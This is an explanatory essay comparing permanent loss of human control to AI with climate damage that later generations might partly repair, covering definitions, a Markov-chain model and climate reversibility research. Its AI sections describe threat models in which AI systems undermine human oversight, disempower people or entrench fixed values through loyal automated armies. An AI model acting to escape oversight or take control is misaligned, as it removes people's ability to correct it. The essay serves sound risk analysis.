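# Permanent loss of human control to AI, compared with repairable climate damage

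## What does the comparison between lost control and climate damage claim?

Climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) could both harm people everywhere, and one way to compare them is to ask whether people could repair the harm afterwards. In a badly warmed world, there would still be people able to work on repairing it, but if people had lost control to AI systems, or AI had fixed the world's values in place, there might be nobody able to reverse course. Some people conclude that AI poses a worse kind of risk than climate change, regardless of which would do more damage.

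Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies current AI, briefly made the comparison in an interview with Reuters on 5 May 2023, soon after he left Google. He called climate change "a huge risk too" but thought the advice on it was easy: "you just stop burning carbon", and "eventually things will be okay". With AI, he said, "it's not at all clear what you should do" (*AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'*, South China Morning Post). Daniel (2023), in *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*, reported that Hinton also saw AI as an existential risk and thought a pause in its development "utterly unrealistic".

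Hinton's remark is partly about knowledge (people know how to limit warming and do not know how to make AI safe) and partly about recovery (once emissions stop, things come right with time). He did not say that a loss to AI would last for ever, and "urgent" is a word about timing. A remedy that nobody knows today may turn up next year. Getting from his remark to a claim about permanence takes several more steps:

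1. Severe warming would leave human agency in place.
2. People who keep their agency can later repair the damage.
3. Some losses of control to AI would remove human agency for good.
4. A future without human agency would be much worse than a damaged future with it.
5. Therefore the irreversibility of AI risk makes it worse in kind than climate risk.

### What the premises commit their advocates to

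Human agency means the capacity of people, acting together, to notice a mistake, decide to change course and carry out the change. Each part can fail while the others still work. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) describe a similar loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and say that nobody is in control without a working one. So human survival alone does not make the first premise true. The premise would be false in a warmed world full of people who could not agree on anything, or who had lost the industry needed to act on what they agreed.

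Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that standard, severe warming is a partial loss of control, because failed harvests and flooded cities stop people from achieving their goals. An advocate of the argument can accept this as long as people in the warmed world could still revise their goals and try again, which Chin and colleagues treat as a separate requirement.

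The premise about AI contains the word "some", so one possible route to permanent loss of control is enough to make it true. That makes the premise fairly easy to defend, but not much use for setting priorities without an estimate of how likely that route is. The conclusion also depends on probabilities, because it compares risks, while the premises compare only outcomes. A person could therefore accept every premise and still think climate change deserves more money this decade.

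One loss can be a thousand times larger than another without being worse in kind, because both can still sit on the same scale. The claim that a future without human agency would be much worse also needs defending, since people who keep control may use it badly. William MacAskill, a philosopher who writes about the long-term future, suspects in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that most readers would rank a civilisation of AIs below a human one. But he sees no strong reason to take a view on that while declining to take one on, say, American versus Chinese hegemony, and he expects futures under human direction to differ dramatically in value. The alternative to lost control is therefore a wide range of futures, some of them terrible.

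### Existential catastrophe, loss of control, disempowerment, lock-in

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes his 2013 definition, which covers the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable development. The paper takes a version centred on humanity from another philosopher, Toby Ord, which covers extinction or an irrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive.

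Both definitions include permanence. Calling a loss of control to AI an existential catastrophe therefore asserts that the loss would be permanent, but gives no evidence that it would be. Neither definition specifies a cause, so a collapse caused by warming would also count as an existential catastrophe if people could never rebuild. In that case, the two dangers would no longer differ in permanence.

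"Loss of control" covers more than permanent loss. Bengio and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use it for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, makes this distinction the first division in his classification, because recoverable cases call for a plan to contain the systems and recover, whereas prevention is the only option when recovery is impossible. The argument from permanence applies only to cases where recovery is impossible. A forecaster who gives 10% to "loss of control" in the broad sense may give far less to a permanent loss, so the 10% should not be used for both.

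The earlier wording in the 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus, an international agenda for AI safety research, is even less clear on this. It describes AI operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". But a path may exist even if nobody can see it yet. People in the middle of a disaster often see no clear way out and later find one.

Experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues report that some find outcomes as extreme as extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026 they judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would allow a loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats this judgement but takes it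 from their report, so it adds little independent evidence. Such judgements also go out of date quickly. The argument does not depend on them, because it concerns what a future loss of control would be like, not whether present systems could cause one.

Humans could lose control to AI gradually as well as suddenly. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on active loss, where AI systems undermine oversight, and set aside passive loss, where people rely on AI so heavily for important decisions that they gradually lose control. Kasirzadeh similarly distinguishes a decisive route, where one abrupt event ends or severely limits humanity's future, from an accumulative route, where smaller AI-driven disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. If the loss is gradual, there may be no clear date when it happened. That makes it harder to know when to act, but does not by itself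 make the loss permanent.

Disempowerment means that people survive but no longer have meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. The term describes people's situation, while "loss of control" describes what the AI systems are doing. Chin and colleagues summarise three forms that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguished in 2024: domination, in which AI systems exercise power over people; incapacitation, in which they undermine people's power to get what is worth having; and disenfranchisement, in which they play the key role in settling humanity's future, though people could still live quite comfortably. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, when AI disrupts the arrangements they depend on.

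Value lock-in means that some event greatly narrows the set of values that powerful actors will ever hold. Writers differ on how permanent this has to be. The EA Forum's *Value lock-in* uses the term only for a state in which nobody can change the values that determine the long-term future. *What is lock-in?* paraphrases MacAskill's 2022 book as requiring only that an ideology or value system take control of some or all of the world and persist for an extremely long time. A regime that fell after ten thousand years would meet MacAskill's definition but not the stricter one. This difference matters for an argument about permanence because people would have a chance to choose again after the regime fell.

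Lock-in can happen even if AI stays under human control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how human groups could use AI, such as loyal automated armies and bureaucracies, to entrench their own views. Most of humanity would then lose its influence, while the few people controlling the AI would keep theirs. Anyone applying the argument to fixed values as well as runaway AI therefore has to specify whose agency counts.

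### How much control, and for how long?

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, tried to sort the possible losses by degree. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control. Of these they kept the 12 concrete enough to put a cost on. They placed each scenario by severity, which is how many people it affects and how badly, and by persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. From this came three degrees:

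| Degree | What it covers | Can people contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, below a threshold of about $1.4 billion | Yes, fairly easily |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Yes, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent events, such as human extinction | No |

The threshold comes from an American government assessment of national risks, adjusted for inflation. Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction.

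The scheme helps distinguish a chatbot wiping a database from human extinction, but it helps less with permanence. Stix and colleagues found persistence too hard to estimate separately in dollars, so they used the same dollar estimate for both axes, and a scenario's position on one fixes its position on the other. The chart therefore cannot show a loss that is moderate but permanent, or enormous but brief. Their notion of persistence also concerns stopping a harm while it unfolds, which they compare to halting a row of dominoes in mid-fall, not standing the fallen ones up again. The climate half of the comparison is about repairing damage after it has happened.

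They also left disempowerment out of scope because of its uncertain nature. That is defensible for their purpose, but the AI argument is about more than extinction because it includes the case where people survive with no say over their future.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, consider people who survive permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Heavy dependence on AI, temporary delegation or a temporary loss of control is not enough by itself. People can hand over many decisions and remain in charge as long as they can challenge the results, replace the systems and change the rules.

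Sienicki and Sienicki use two quantities to distinguish these conditions. H measures, from 0 to 1, how much effective agency people have at a given time. Q is the probability that people keep or recover meaningful agency once a specified hazardous AI process is under way. During a brief AI takeover, H might be near zero and Q quite high. A prosperous society that was slowly handing over its institutions to AI might have H near one while Q fell year by year, without anyone living there feeling that much had changed. Neither number shows that a loss is permanent, because even a low Q is a forecast that could be wrong.

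They ask for an explanation of why restoration would remain impossible. Evidence of severe harm is not enough, and in discussing collapsed civilisations they add that failure to recover by a particular date does not prove permanence either. This standard is hard to meet for the claim that humans would permanently lose control to AI, since nobody can observe that control never returns. Anyone who claims that warming would cause an irreversible collapse also has to explain why the survivors could not rebuild.

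### A small way out changes the long run

In probability theory, an absorbing state is a state that a system never leaves once it has entered. The term is used for Markov chains, which are models of a system that moves from state to state in steps, where the chances at each step depend only on the present state. When the system is in an absorbing state, the probability of staying there at the next step is 1.

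The comparison can be illustrated by a chain with three states: people in control with an undamaged climate, people in control with a damaged climate, and control lost. Each step lasts a decade. Warming moves the world from the first state to the second, and repair moves it back, at whatever rates one likes. In either of these two states, the assumed chance of losing control to AI is 1% per decade, and people never regain control once it is lost. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

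The chance of losing control is the same whether the climate is damaged or repaired, so climate damage and repair don't affect the chance of staying in control, even if people repair the climate perfectly several times. The chance of staying in control is 0.99 for one decade, 0.99 × 0.99 for two, and 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, for a hundred. It falls below one half after 69 decades and tends to zero after that.

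The next case gives people a 1% chance per decade of regaining control. Over a long enough period, losses and recoveries of control must balance. If a is the chance of loss per decade and r is the chance of recovery, the long-run share of time without control is a ÷ (a + r), which is 50% when both are 1%. The table shows the chance that people are in control at various dates if they start in control.

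| Recovery chance per decade | After 10 decades | After 100 decades | After 1,000 decades | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.4% | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 39% | 9% | 9% |
| 1% | 90.9% | 57% | 50% | 50% |

The top and bottom rows differ only by a 1% chance of recovery per decade, but their long-run results are very different. The argument therefore depends on whether recovery is possible and how likely it is. If the chance is 0.1% per decade, people are in control only 9% of the time, and an average spell without control lasts 1,000 decades, or 10,000 years. Strictly speaking, such a state is not absorbing, but that distinction might matter little to the people born into it.

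The three rows differ by half a percentage point in the first century. Someone who looks only at that century, or who discounts later years heavily, will see almost no difference between a permanent loss and a recoverable one.

The slide to zero in the top row also depends on the assumption that the danger never shrinks. Suppose the chance of losing control is 1% in the first decade and falls by a tenth each decade after that, as it might if people got steadily better at making AI safe. Then the chance of never losing control settles at about 90%, even though the absorbing state is still there. The inability to leave a state is a reason to worry about it, but doesn't prove that the world will end up in it.

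The chain also builds in the first premise by giving the damaged world the same 1% chance of losing control each decade as the undamaged one. If warming weakened institutions enough to raise that chance to 2%, humans in a world that stayed damaged throughout would have a 13% chance of still being in control after 100 decades, down from 37%. Kasirzadeh's accumulative route gives one reason to think the two dangers might combine this way, because in her account a society already weakened by AI is more likely to collapse when outside events add to the strain.

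## What damage from severe warming could later generations repair?

The three-state chain had a single repair step from a damaged climate to an undamaged one, but no single step could restore the real climate. Later generations could lower the temperature again if they worked at it for long enough. They could slow sea level rise but probably not reverse it for many centuries, and they could not undo the deaths that warming had caused.

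How much damage later generations would have to repair depends on how warm the world gets. The UN Environment Programme compares countries' action on emissions with their pledges every year. In October 2026, it found that current policies could lead to 2.8°C of warming above pre-industrial levels by 2100, and more after that, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The projection is 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges and make similar efforts afterwards, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their additional net-zero targets. The world has already warmed by roughly 1.4°C, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*.

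Seven weeks earlier, a separate UNEP report called *Limiting Overshoot* gave a lower figure for current policies, 2.6°C, according to Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*. Population Connection describes that figure as a median, so warming is as likely to end up above it as below. Several of UNEP's October figures are levels that the world has a 66% chance of staying under. If 2.8°C is one of them, the two figures are compatible. Neither is a worst case, and Interia's *ONZ bije na alarm. Ziemia osiągnie punkt bez powrotu w tym stuleciu* (2026), a Polish news report, mentions a 10% risk of more than 3.4°C.

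### Bringing the temperature back down

If people bring carbon dioxide emissions to net zero, adding no more to the air than they remove, warming more or less stops, but the temperature stays near its peak. Geoffrey Hinton's expectation that things would come right eventually once people stop burning carbon is therefore only partly true. To cool the planet, people have to remove more carbon dioxide than they add, for example by growing forests or by filtering the gas from the air and burying it. Climate scientists use the word "overshoot" for a period when warming exceeds a target before coming back below it.

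UNEP has worked out the smallest overshoot of 1.5°C that is still possible (summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair, *UN Emissions Gap Report*, 2026). Warming would peak at 1.7–1.8°C and have about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100, a reversal of about a quarter of a degree. To achieve this, countries would have to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035 and remove roughly 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the century. UNEP thinks it uncertain whether people can remove that much.

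A world that reached 2.8°C of warming would have to reverse 1.3°C to return to 1.5°C. IIASA's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* cites an estimate from UNEP's 2025 report that reversing each 0.1°C means removing about five years of current carbon dioxide emissions. Reversing 1.3°C would therefore mean removing about 65 years of emissions, or about 2,600 billion tonnes at the present 40 billion tonnes a year.

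Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfidence in climate overshoot*, estimate that about 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide are now removed each year, excluding forest planting. They say removal would have to grow more than a thousandfold by 2050. The table shows roughly how long it would take to return from 2.8°C to 1.5°C at various rates of removal, assuming that all other emissions have stopped and that the five-year rule still works for such a large reversal.

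| Net removal per year | How this compares | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million tonnes | Present removal, forests aside | 1.3 million years |
| 2 billion tonnes | A thousand times as much | 1,300 years |
| 10 billion tonnes | A quarter of today's emissions | 260 years |
| 20 billion tonnes | Half of today's emissions | 130 years |

To finish the job in a little over a century, people would need a removal industry that handles half as much carbon dioxide as the world now emits. But according to Argus Media, UNEP found that even optimistic growth in removal is unlikely to reverse more than "a few tenths of a degree" of warming by 2100. UNEP also thinks removal can credibly help bring warming back below 1.5°C this century only if the peak stays well below 2°C. If current policies continue, people born after 2100 would have to do almost all of the repair.

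These sums also treat the climate's response as known, but it could be milder or harsher than the middle estimate. To test how much this matters, Schleussner and colleagues took an emissions path that reaches net-zero carbon dioxide around mid-century and, on the middle estimate, peaks close to 1.5°C without any net removal. They ran it through a simple climate model 2,237 times, varying the model's settings within physically plausible ranges, and calculated how much net removal each run needed to be at 1.5°C in 2100. At least a quarter of the runs needed none, but another quarter needed more than 400 billion tonnes.

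Schleussner and colleagues conclude from this that people should build up the capacity to remove several hundred billion tonnes as a hedge, even if they hope never to use it for that purpose. They think this "might be just about possible" within sustainable limits, as long as people don't use up that capacity offsetting emissions they could have cut. The hedge might still be too small. Simple models are based on little data about how the climate responds to removal, and even the more complex models used to calibrate them may miss abrupt releases of carbon from thawing ground or burning forests. The paper's emissions path was also far lower than the one current policies would produce. A world at 2.8°C would have to remove much more, with the same uncertainty.

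### Does the old climate come back with the old temperature?

If the global average temperature returned to 1.5°C, heatwaves would probably ease in most places. Regional weather is less certain because it also depends on winds and ocean currents, which may take longer to recover.

Smith, Ramme and colleagues (2026), in *Overshoot and (ir)reversibility to 2300 in two CO2-emissions driven Earth System models*, examined this using two full-scale climate models, one Norwegian and one German. In the scenario they studied most closely, emissions follow a very high path until 2040 and then fall fast. By 2100 people are removing about 19 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide a year than they emit, and they keep this up for 40 years before winding it down. That rate is close to the one in the fastest-removal row of the table.

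The two models give different results for the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north towards Europe. In the German model, it weakens as the world warms and strengthens again as the world cools. In the Norwegian model, it weakens far more, stays weak for decades after the peak and takes more than a century to recover. While it is weak, parts of the North Atlantic are colder than before industrialisation, even though the world as a whole is 1.35°C warmer.

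In the Norwegian model, the world cools from 2060 to 2150, then warms again by around 0.8°C in the second half of the 22nd century. Smith and colleagues attribute this partly to heat that the Southern Ocean had stored and partly to the recovery of the Atlantic circulation. A government that declared the repair finished in 2150 because temperatures had fallen would have been wrong.

Two models are too few to show which behaviour is more realistic. Smith and colleagues mention other models in which the circulation stays weak, or keeps weakening as if it were collapsing. They also did not study extreme weather, so their results are little guide to how far floods and droughts would ease. Schleussner, Högner and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Regional Climate Reversibility and Stabilization After Temperature Overshoot*, are using machine learning to identify which regions return to their old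 temperatures by 2300 and which settle into new ones. For now, people have better grounds for calling global temperature recoverable than any other part of the climate, but it might not stay at the level they return it to.

### Seas and ice sheets

The sea keeps rising long after the air stops warming, because heat takes centuries to spread into the deep ocean, where it makes the water expand, and because ice sheets keep melting. In both models Smith and colleagues used, the expansion of seawater kept raising the sea until the runs ended in 2300, although the temperature had peaked in the 21st century. The oceans also kept losing oxygen, which harms marine life. Smith and colleagues call both changes largely irreversible on the timescale of their simulations.

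Removing carbon dioxide from the air would reduce later sea-level rise but not prevent it. Schleussner and colleagues compared scenarios in which the temperature stays at its peak with scenarios in which it then falls by 0.03–0.04°C per decade. By 2300, the sea had risen about 40 cm less in the cooling scenarios, or about 1.5 metres less at the high end of the range. Many coastal towns could survive the smaller rise but not the larger one, so this is a good reason to cool the planet.

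Schleussner and colleagues also estimated how much an overshoot would add to sea-level rise. Without one, they expect a rise of about 80 cm by 2300. Each century spent above 1.5°C adds about 40 cm to that. The two 40 cm figures measure different things and match only by coincidence. At the cooling rate they assumed, getting from 2.8°C down to 1.5°C would take between 325 and 430 years. Multiplying 40 cm by three or four centuries may not give a reliable estimate, because they warn that the straight-line relationship may hold only for the kind of path they studied.

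Some slow effects look small. One estimate is that carbon from thawing permafrost and warming peatlands adds only about 0.02°C to the global temperature in 2300 for each century of overshoot, or 0.04°C at the high end.

The ice sheets are a bigger worry. Li (2026), in *Stability and reversibility of ice sheets in climate overshoot scenarios*, simulated Greenland and Antarctica under several overshoot paths. Net removal of carbon dioxide greatly reduced ice loss from Greenland but did less to stop the retreat of the West Antarctic ice sheet. Much of that sheet rests on ground below sea level, and earlier studies suggest that warming above 2°C could push it past a threshold after which it would keep retreating and raise sea level by several metres. Li reported the simulation results in a conference abstract that gives no figures for the size of the difference between the two ice sheets.

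Parts of West Antarctica have quite possibly crossed that line already, according to a report on the world's ice described in Deccan Herald. The report adds that people could still slow the loss drastically, especially if warming fell back below 1°C in the next century. Schleussner and colleagues likewise think the long-term danger of crossing such thresholds may stay substantial above 1°C. If so, returning to 1.5°C would leave much of that danger in place. By the five-year rule, going from 2.8°C to 1°C would require removing about 3,600 billion tonnes, a thousand billion more than a return to 1.5°C would.

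In *Stabilizing time-lagged climate impacts requires net-negative emissions for centuries*, Bednar, Baklanov and colleagues (2026) used simplified models that combine the economy and the climate to study what it would take to stabilise sea level and permafrost thaw at the lowest levels still attainable. They found that the world would need net-negative emissions until well after 2300, at least ten generations from now. It is hard to call this damage "recoverable" if people have to keep holding it back for that long.

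### Losses that cooling does not undo

Warming of 1.5°C would destroy at least 70% of the world's coral reefs, and 2°C would destroy 99%, according to Dawn. At 2.8°C, almost none would be left. If some corals survived in cooler waters or in tanks, people might grow new reefs from them, though nobody can be sure that the old communities of fish and other animals would return. Cooling the ocean would not bring back a species that had died out everywhere. Stored seeds and frozen tissue could one day help people restore some extinct species, but only those whose seeds or tissue had been saved.

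Later generations could not undo the deaths from heatwaves and floods, or the other harm people had already suffered, even if warming returned to 1.5°C in the year 2400. Schleussner and colleagues count excess deaths from extreme heat among the lasting effects of an overshoot, along with harm to health, schooling and livelihoods that can pass from one generation to the next. They describe the human losses from an overshoot as "typically irreversible" and expect the poor to suffer most.

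Severe warming can also destroy places. UNEP's September report projects that many nations and communities will suffer irreversible losses even if the world gets back below 1.5°C, and that small islands and low-lying coastal cities will be lost, according to The Irish Times' *Battle to halt global heating at 1.5 degrees is lost* (2026). If an island's people scatter to several countries, their grandchildren may not speak the same language or know the same customs. Their descendants could in principle resettle the island if the sea ever fell, but the society that lived there would be gone.

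Byers, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2026), in *Climate overshoot legacy*, object that climate debates fail to separate the easing of a hazard from recovery of what it damaged. Extreme heat may recede when the temperature falls, but the farms, towns and institutions it damaged do not recover just because the heat has gone. Their recovery depends on how large, long and fast the overshoot was, and on how vulnerable the society was to begin with. The same overshoot might be a manageable expense for a rich country and a permanent loss for a poor one. The paper offers a framework for sorting damage but does not estimate how much is repairable and how much is permanent. Even so, the framework shows that no purely physical list of reversible and irreversible damage can be complete, because recovery also depends on money and government.

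Historians say that Europe recovered from the Black Death and two world wars, meaning that its societies rebuilt and flourished even though the dead never came back. A warmed world might recover from a great deal in the same sense, despite enormous permanent losses to the people and species that didn't survive. Anyone who calls climate damage recoverable when comparing it with loss of control to AI should say whether they mean that civilisation could rebuild or that the losses themselves could be undone.

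### Every repair needs somebody to keep paying

All these repair scenarios assume that people will be willing and able to keep removing carbon dioxide. A researcher can fix net removal at 10 billion tonnes a year in a model, but in practice somebody has to build the plants, supply them with energy, protect the forests from fire and check that the buried gas stays underground. If removal cost $100 a tonne, which is optimistic for machines that filter air, removing 10 billion tonnes a year would cost $1 trillion a year, or about 1% of what the world economy now produces. A prosperous world could afford that, but it would have to keep paying for 260 years to get from 2.8°C to 1.5°C, including during wars, recessions and changes of government.

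The people who pay would also get little of the benefit. At the cooling rates that Schleussner and colleagues assumed, the temperature would fall by less than 0.2°C over a person's whole working life. They estimate that the prospect of later cooling would affect decisions about flood walls or building standards only if planners looked at least 50 years ahead. The European Union's adaptation strategy covers only three decades. So each generation would have to pay for the removal and also protect itself against the heat of its own time.

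Debra Roberts, who co-wrote UNEP's September report, told Carrier Management (2026) that countries' ambition will determine whether overshoot "lasts for decades or lasts for millennia". Climate damage could also make carbon removal harder. Byers and colleagues point out that continuing changes to the climate degrade the ecosystems that people would rely on to absorb carbon. Smith and colleagues found that in their overshoot simulations the land began releasing carbon around 2100 and continued to do so, which would cancel some of what people removed.

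Some researchers have proposed a quicker fix: reflecting a little sunlight away from the Earth to hold the temperature down until carbon removal catches up. Later generations would still have to remove the carbon. Schleussner and colleagues note that if the climate responded badly or emissions stayed high, people might have to keep up both efforts for several centuries.

The argument's second premise, that people who keep their agency can later repair the damage, is therefore too strong. They could repair part of it if they also kept their wealth, their industry and enough agreement to spend on strangers for centuries. Whether warming would leave them with those things is a separate question. In the chain, repair would lead to a fourth state, where the temperature is back to normal but the seas are higher and many species, homelands and people are gone. The undamaged world can't be reached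 from that state, so those losses are as permanent as any from losing control to AI, although people would still control what happens next.

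## Could warming take away people's ability to repair it?

Organised and fairly wealthy people would need several centuries to cool a badly warmed world. The argument's first premise is that such people would still exist despite severe warming. The damage would be permanent only if warming permanently took away people's ability to repair it in every part of the world.

### Why people would probably still be able to act

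Nobody has established a way for warming to kill everyone or disable every society. Toby Ord looked for one in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk. He thought human emissions were probably too small to set off a runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans boil away. Heat and humidity could make large regions deadly, but he argued that many coasts and highlands would stay below the lethal limit even with 20°C of warming. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and about 1 in 10 from AI. Both numbers are his own judgement, not the output of a model. His argument about coasts and highlands shows that some people would survive, but not that they could run a carbon removal industry.

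How much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes is also uncertain. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, the UN's climate science panel (the IPCC) has narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to 2.5–4°C, which makes the most extreme scenarios less likely. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) draws on the same IPCC assessment but stresses the 18% chance that a doubling would cause more than 4.5°C. It also cites simulations in which the breakup of low clouds over the oceans adds about 8°C, at carbon dioxide levels the world could approach this century, though it calls such effects largely speculative.

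Even if warming brought down industrial civilisation, Ord thinks the survivors could probably rebuild it. Civilisations have arisen independently at least seven times. People rebuilding would start with domesticated crops and animals, and with worked metal from the ruins. Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013), in *Double Catastrophe*, add that remote farming communities would be better placed than elites in bunkers, who may not know how to grow food.

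However, William MacAskill worries in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that survivors might lack the easily reached coal they would need to industrialise again. This shortage is more likely in a severely warmed world, because burning coal is one of the main causes of warming. Ord is less worried, because abandoned mines would make the remaining coal easier to reach than it was in the 18th century.

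The seven civilisations are also weaker evidence than they seem. Kemp and colleagues point out that large farming societies with cities arose only after the climate became stable about 12,000 years ago. Humans had already existed for a few hundred thousand years without founding any. All seven cases therefore come from one unusually stable period, so they are little evidence of whether people could rebuild in a climate that is hot and still changing. Survivors would have better prospects if the warming had stopped and the weather had settled into a new pattern.

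### Famine, conflict and failing states

Kemp and colleagues think researchers have badly neglected the worst cases. They expect more of the danger to come from damage spreading between systems than from heat alone. For example, harvests might fail in several countries at once, and their governments might ban food exports. Importing countries would then go hungry, and those with weak governments might fall into conflict or break apart.

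The evidence is best for the first step. Kemp and colleagues cite an estimate that, in the four top maize-producing regions, the yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of production rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. Stored grain could cover one such loss but not a loss almost every year. But farmers facing losses that often would have strong reason to change crops or move.

The political steps are harder to measure. In a scenario with fairly high emissions and fast population growth, about 2 billion people in 2070 would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, compared with 30 million now. Many of these places have fragile governments today. But the scenario reaches 2.8°C of warming about 30 years earlier than UNEP projects under current policies, and which governments are fragile may change by 2070.

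Kemp and colleagues define a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's people and severe disruption of vital systems such as food. That would kill about 2 billion people and leave about 6 billion alive. They set aside the usual definition of existential risk, which refers to lasting loss, because they find it too ambiguous. Most of their evidence therefore concerns how large a disaster could be, with little on whether people would recover.

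Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agree that researchers should study these scenarios but think scientists and the public already overemphasize catastrophe. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, maintain that the risks are neglected and plausible. The two groups disagree mostly about how much attention these risks should get, and either could be right about that without knowing how likely a collapse is.

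### Too busy coping to fix the cause

A society could keep its government and factories and still become worse at repairing the climate, because coping with the damage takes up so much of its effort. *Derailment risk* (Laybourn, Evans and Dyke, 2023) describes this in terms of "work", which includes the labour, money, materials and attention that people can devote to environmental action. Warming increases the work needed, for instance when burning forests release more carbon. It also reduces the work available, because heat slows labourers and emergencies take up governments' time and money. If the available work doesn't grow fast enough, the climate gets worse and the shortfall widens. Laybourn, Henry Throp and Suzannah Sherman call this a "doom loop" in *1.5°C*, a report published earlier that year by the think tank IPPR.

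Laybourn and colleagues illustrate the danger with a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation. They cite an OECD study in which such a collapse, on top of 2.5°C of warming, eliminates about half of the remaining land suitable for wheat and maize. Governments would have to concentrate on feeding people, and cutting emissions could become a lower priority.

However, disasters can also persuade voters to support climate action. Laybourn and colleagues found too little research to say which effect would be stronger, so they put a question mark on that link in their diagram. Their model has no numbers and shows how derailment could happen, but not how likely it is.

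Governments could probably still afford carbon removal after terrible losses from warming, but they might stop cooperating long before they ran out of money. If removal cost 1% of today's world output, the same bill would be only 2% of output in a world half as rich. Cooperation could break down for generations, though later governments might still restore it.

In *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt (2025) describe a more general pattern, in which a threat weakens its victim's capacity to respond to that same threat, as HIV does by destroying the immune system. They distinguish the capacities to reason about a problem, to coordinate a response and to implement it, which correspond closely to the three parts of human agency. They think the point of no return usually comes well before the victim is at its weakest. They admit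 they have no tight argument that most existential risks work this way.

Warming fits this pattern only loosely. It would probably damage coordination most, while people would still know roughly what was wrong and what to do about it. One of Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt's examples is a criminal gang taking over a city, which gains power by corrupting the police and so has a reason to keep doing it. Warming, by contrast, does no particular harm to the governments that resist it. A collapsing economy would also burn less coal and oil, which would limit further warming, although the carbon already in the air would keep the world hot.

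### A collapse while people are reflecting sunlight

In one scenario, the brake fails because the collapse itself sets off rapid warming. Baum and colleagues imagine a world that keeps cool by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. This would be cheap. *The Geoengineering Put* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) cites an estimate of $10–20 billion a year at full scale.

The particles would only hide the warming. Suppose people keep emitting until there is enough carbon in the air for 2.8°C of warming, while the particles hold the temperature at 1.5°C. Hartzmark and Shue call the hidden 1.3°C "ecological debt". People don't feel it as long as planes keep releasing the particles.

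A pandemic or a nuclear war could then stop the spraying flights. If many countries could keep the programme going, only an enormous disaster would stop it. Baum and colleagues think neither world war would have been large enough, because major industrial countries were still functioning after both. Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, estimate that world output would have to fall by more than 90% before spraying cost the 20 largest economies 1% of their remaining income. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21%.

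About half of the particles would fall out of the upper atmosphere within nine months, and the warming they had offset would start to appear. Baum and colleagues cite simulations in which the temperature rises by around 2°C per decade, ten times the current rate. But the speed depends on how much warming the particles were offsetting. Parker and Irvine's rule of thumb is that about half of it would appear in the first decade. They also estimate that people could end the spraying gently by phasing it out over 50 years for each degree of warming it offsets. The table applies both rules.

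| Hidden warming | Rise in the first decade after a sudden stop | Time needed to stop gently |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4°C | 0.2°C | 20 years |
| 1.3°C | 0.65°C | 65 years |
| 4°C | 2°C | 200 years |

By these rules, a rise of 2°C in a decade requires about 4°C of hidden warming. A world that followed current policies to 2100 while holding the temperature at 1.5°C would have much less hidden warming. If the cooling suddenly stopped, that world would warm at about three times the current rate, which is still very fast for people who have just lost their industry.

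The survivors would mostly be farmers. Baum and colleagues expect them to run out of stored fertiliser and fuel and go back to working by hand. Once the heat arrived, a few very hot days at the wrong point in the season could ruin a crop, though farmers could get through some bad years by storing grain and trading with other regions. The speed of the change might be worse than the heat, because a different crop might suit the region every few years, and the farmers might have neither the right seed nor anyone to tell them what to plant. If the first disaster was a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities might chill the world before the rapid warming began.

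Baum and colleagues cannot rule out that humans would go extinct or that survivors would never rebuild. They also think the survivors might adapt and end up with a stronger civilisation than before. They say there is "virtually zero understanding" of how a society that had already collapsed would cope with such rapid warming.

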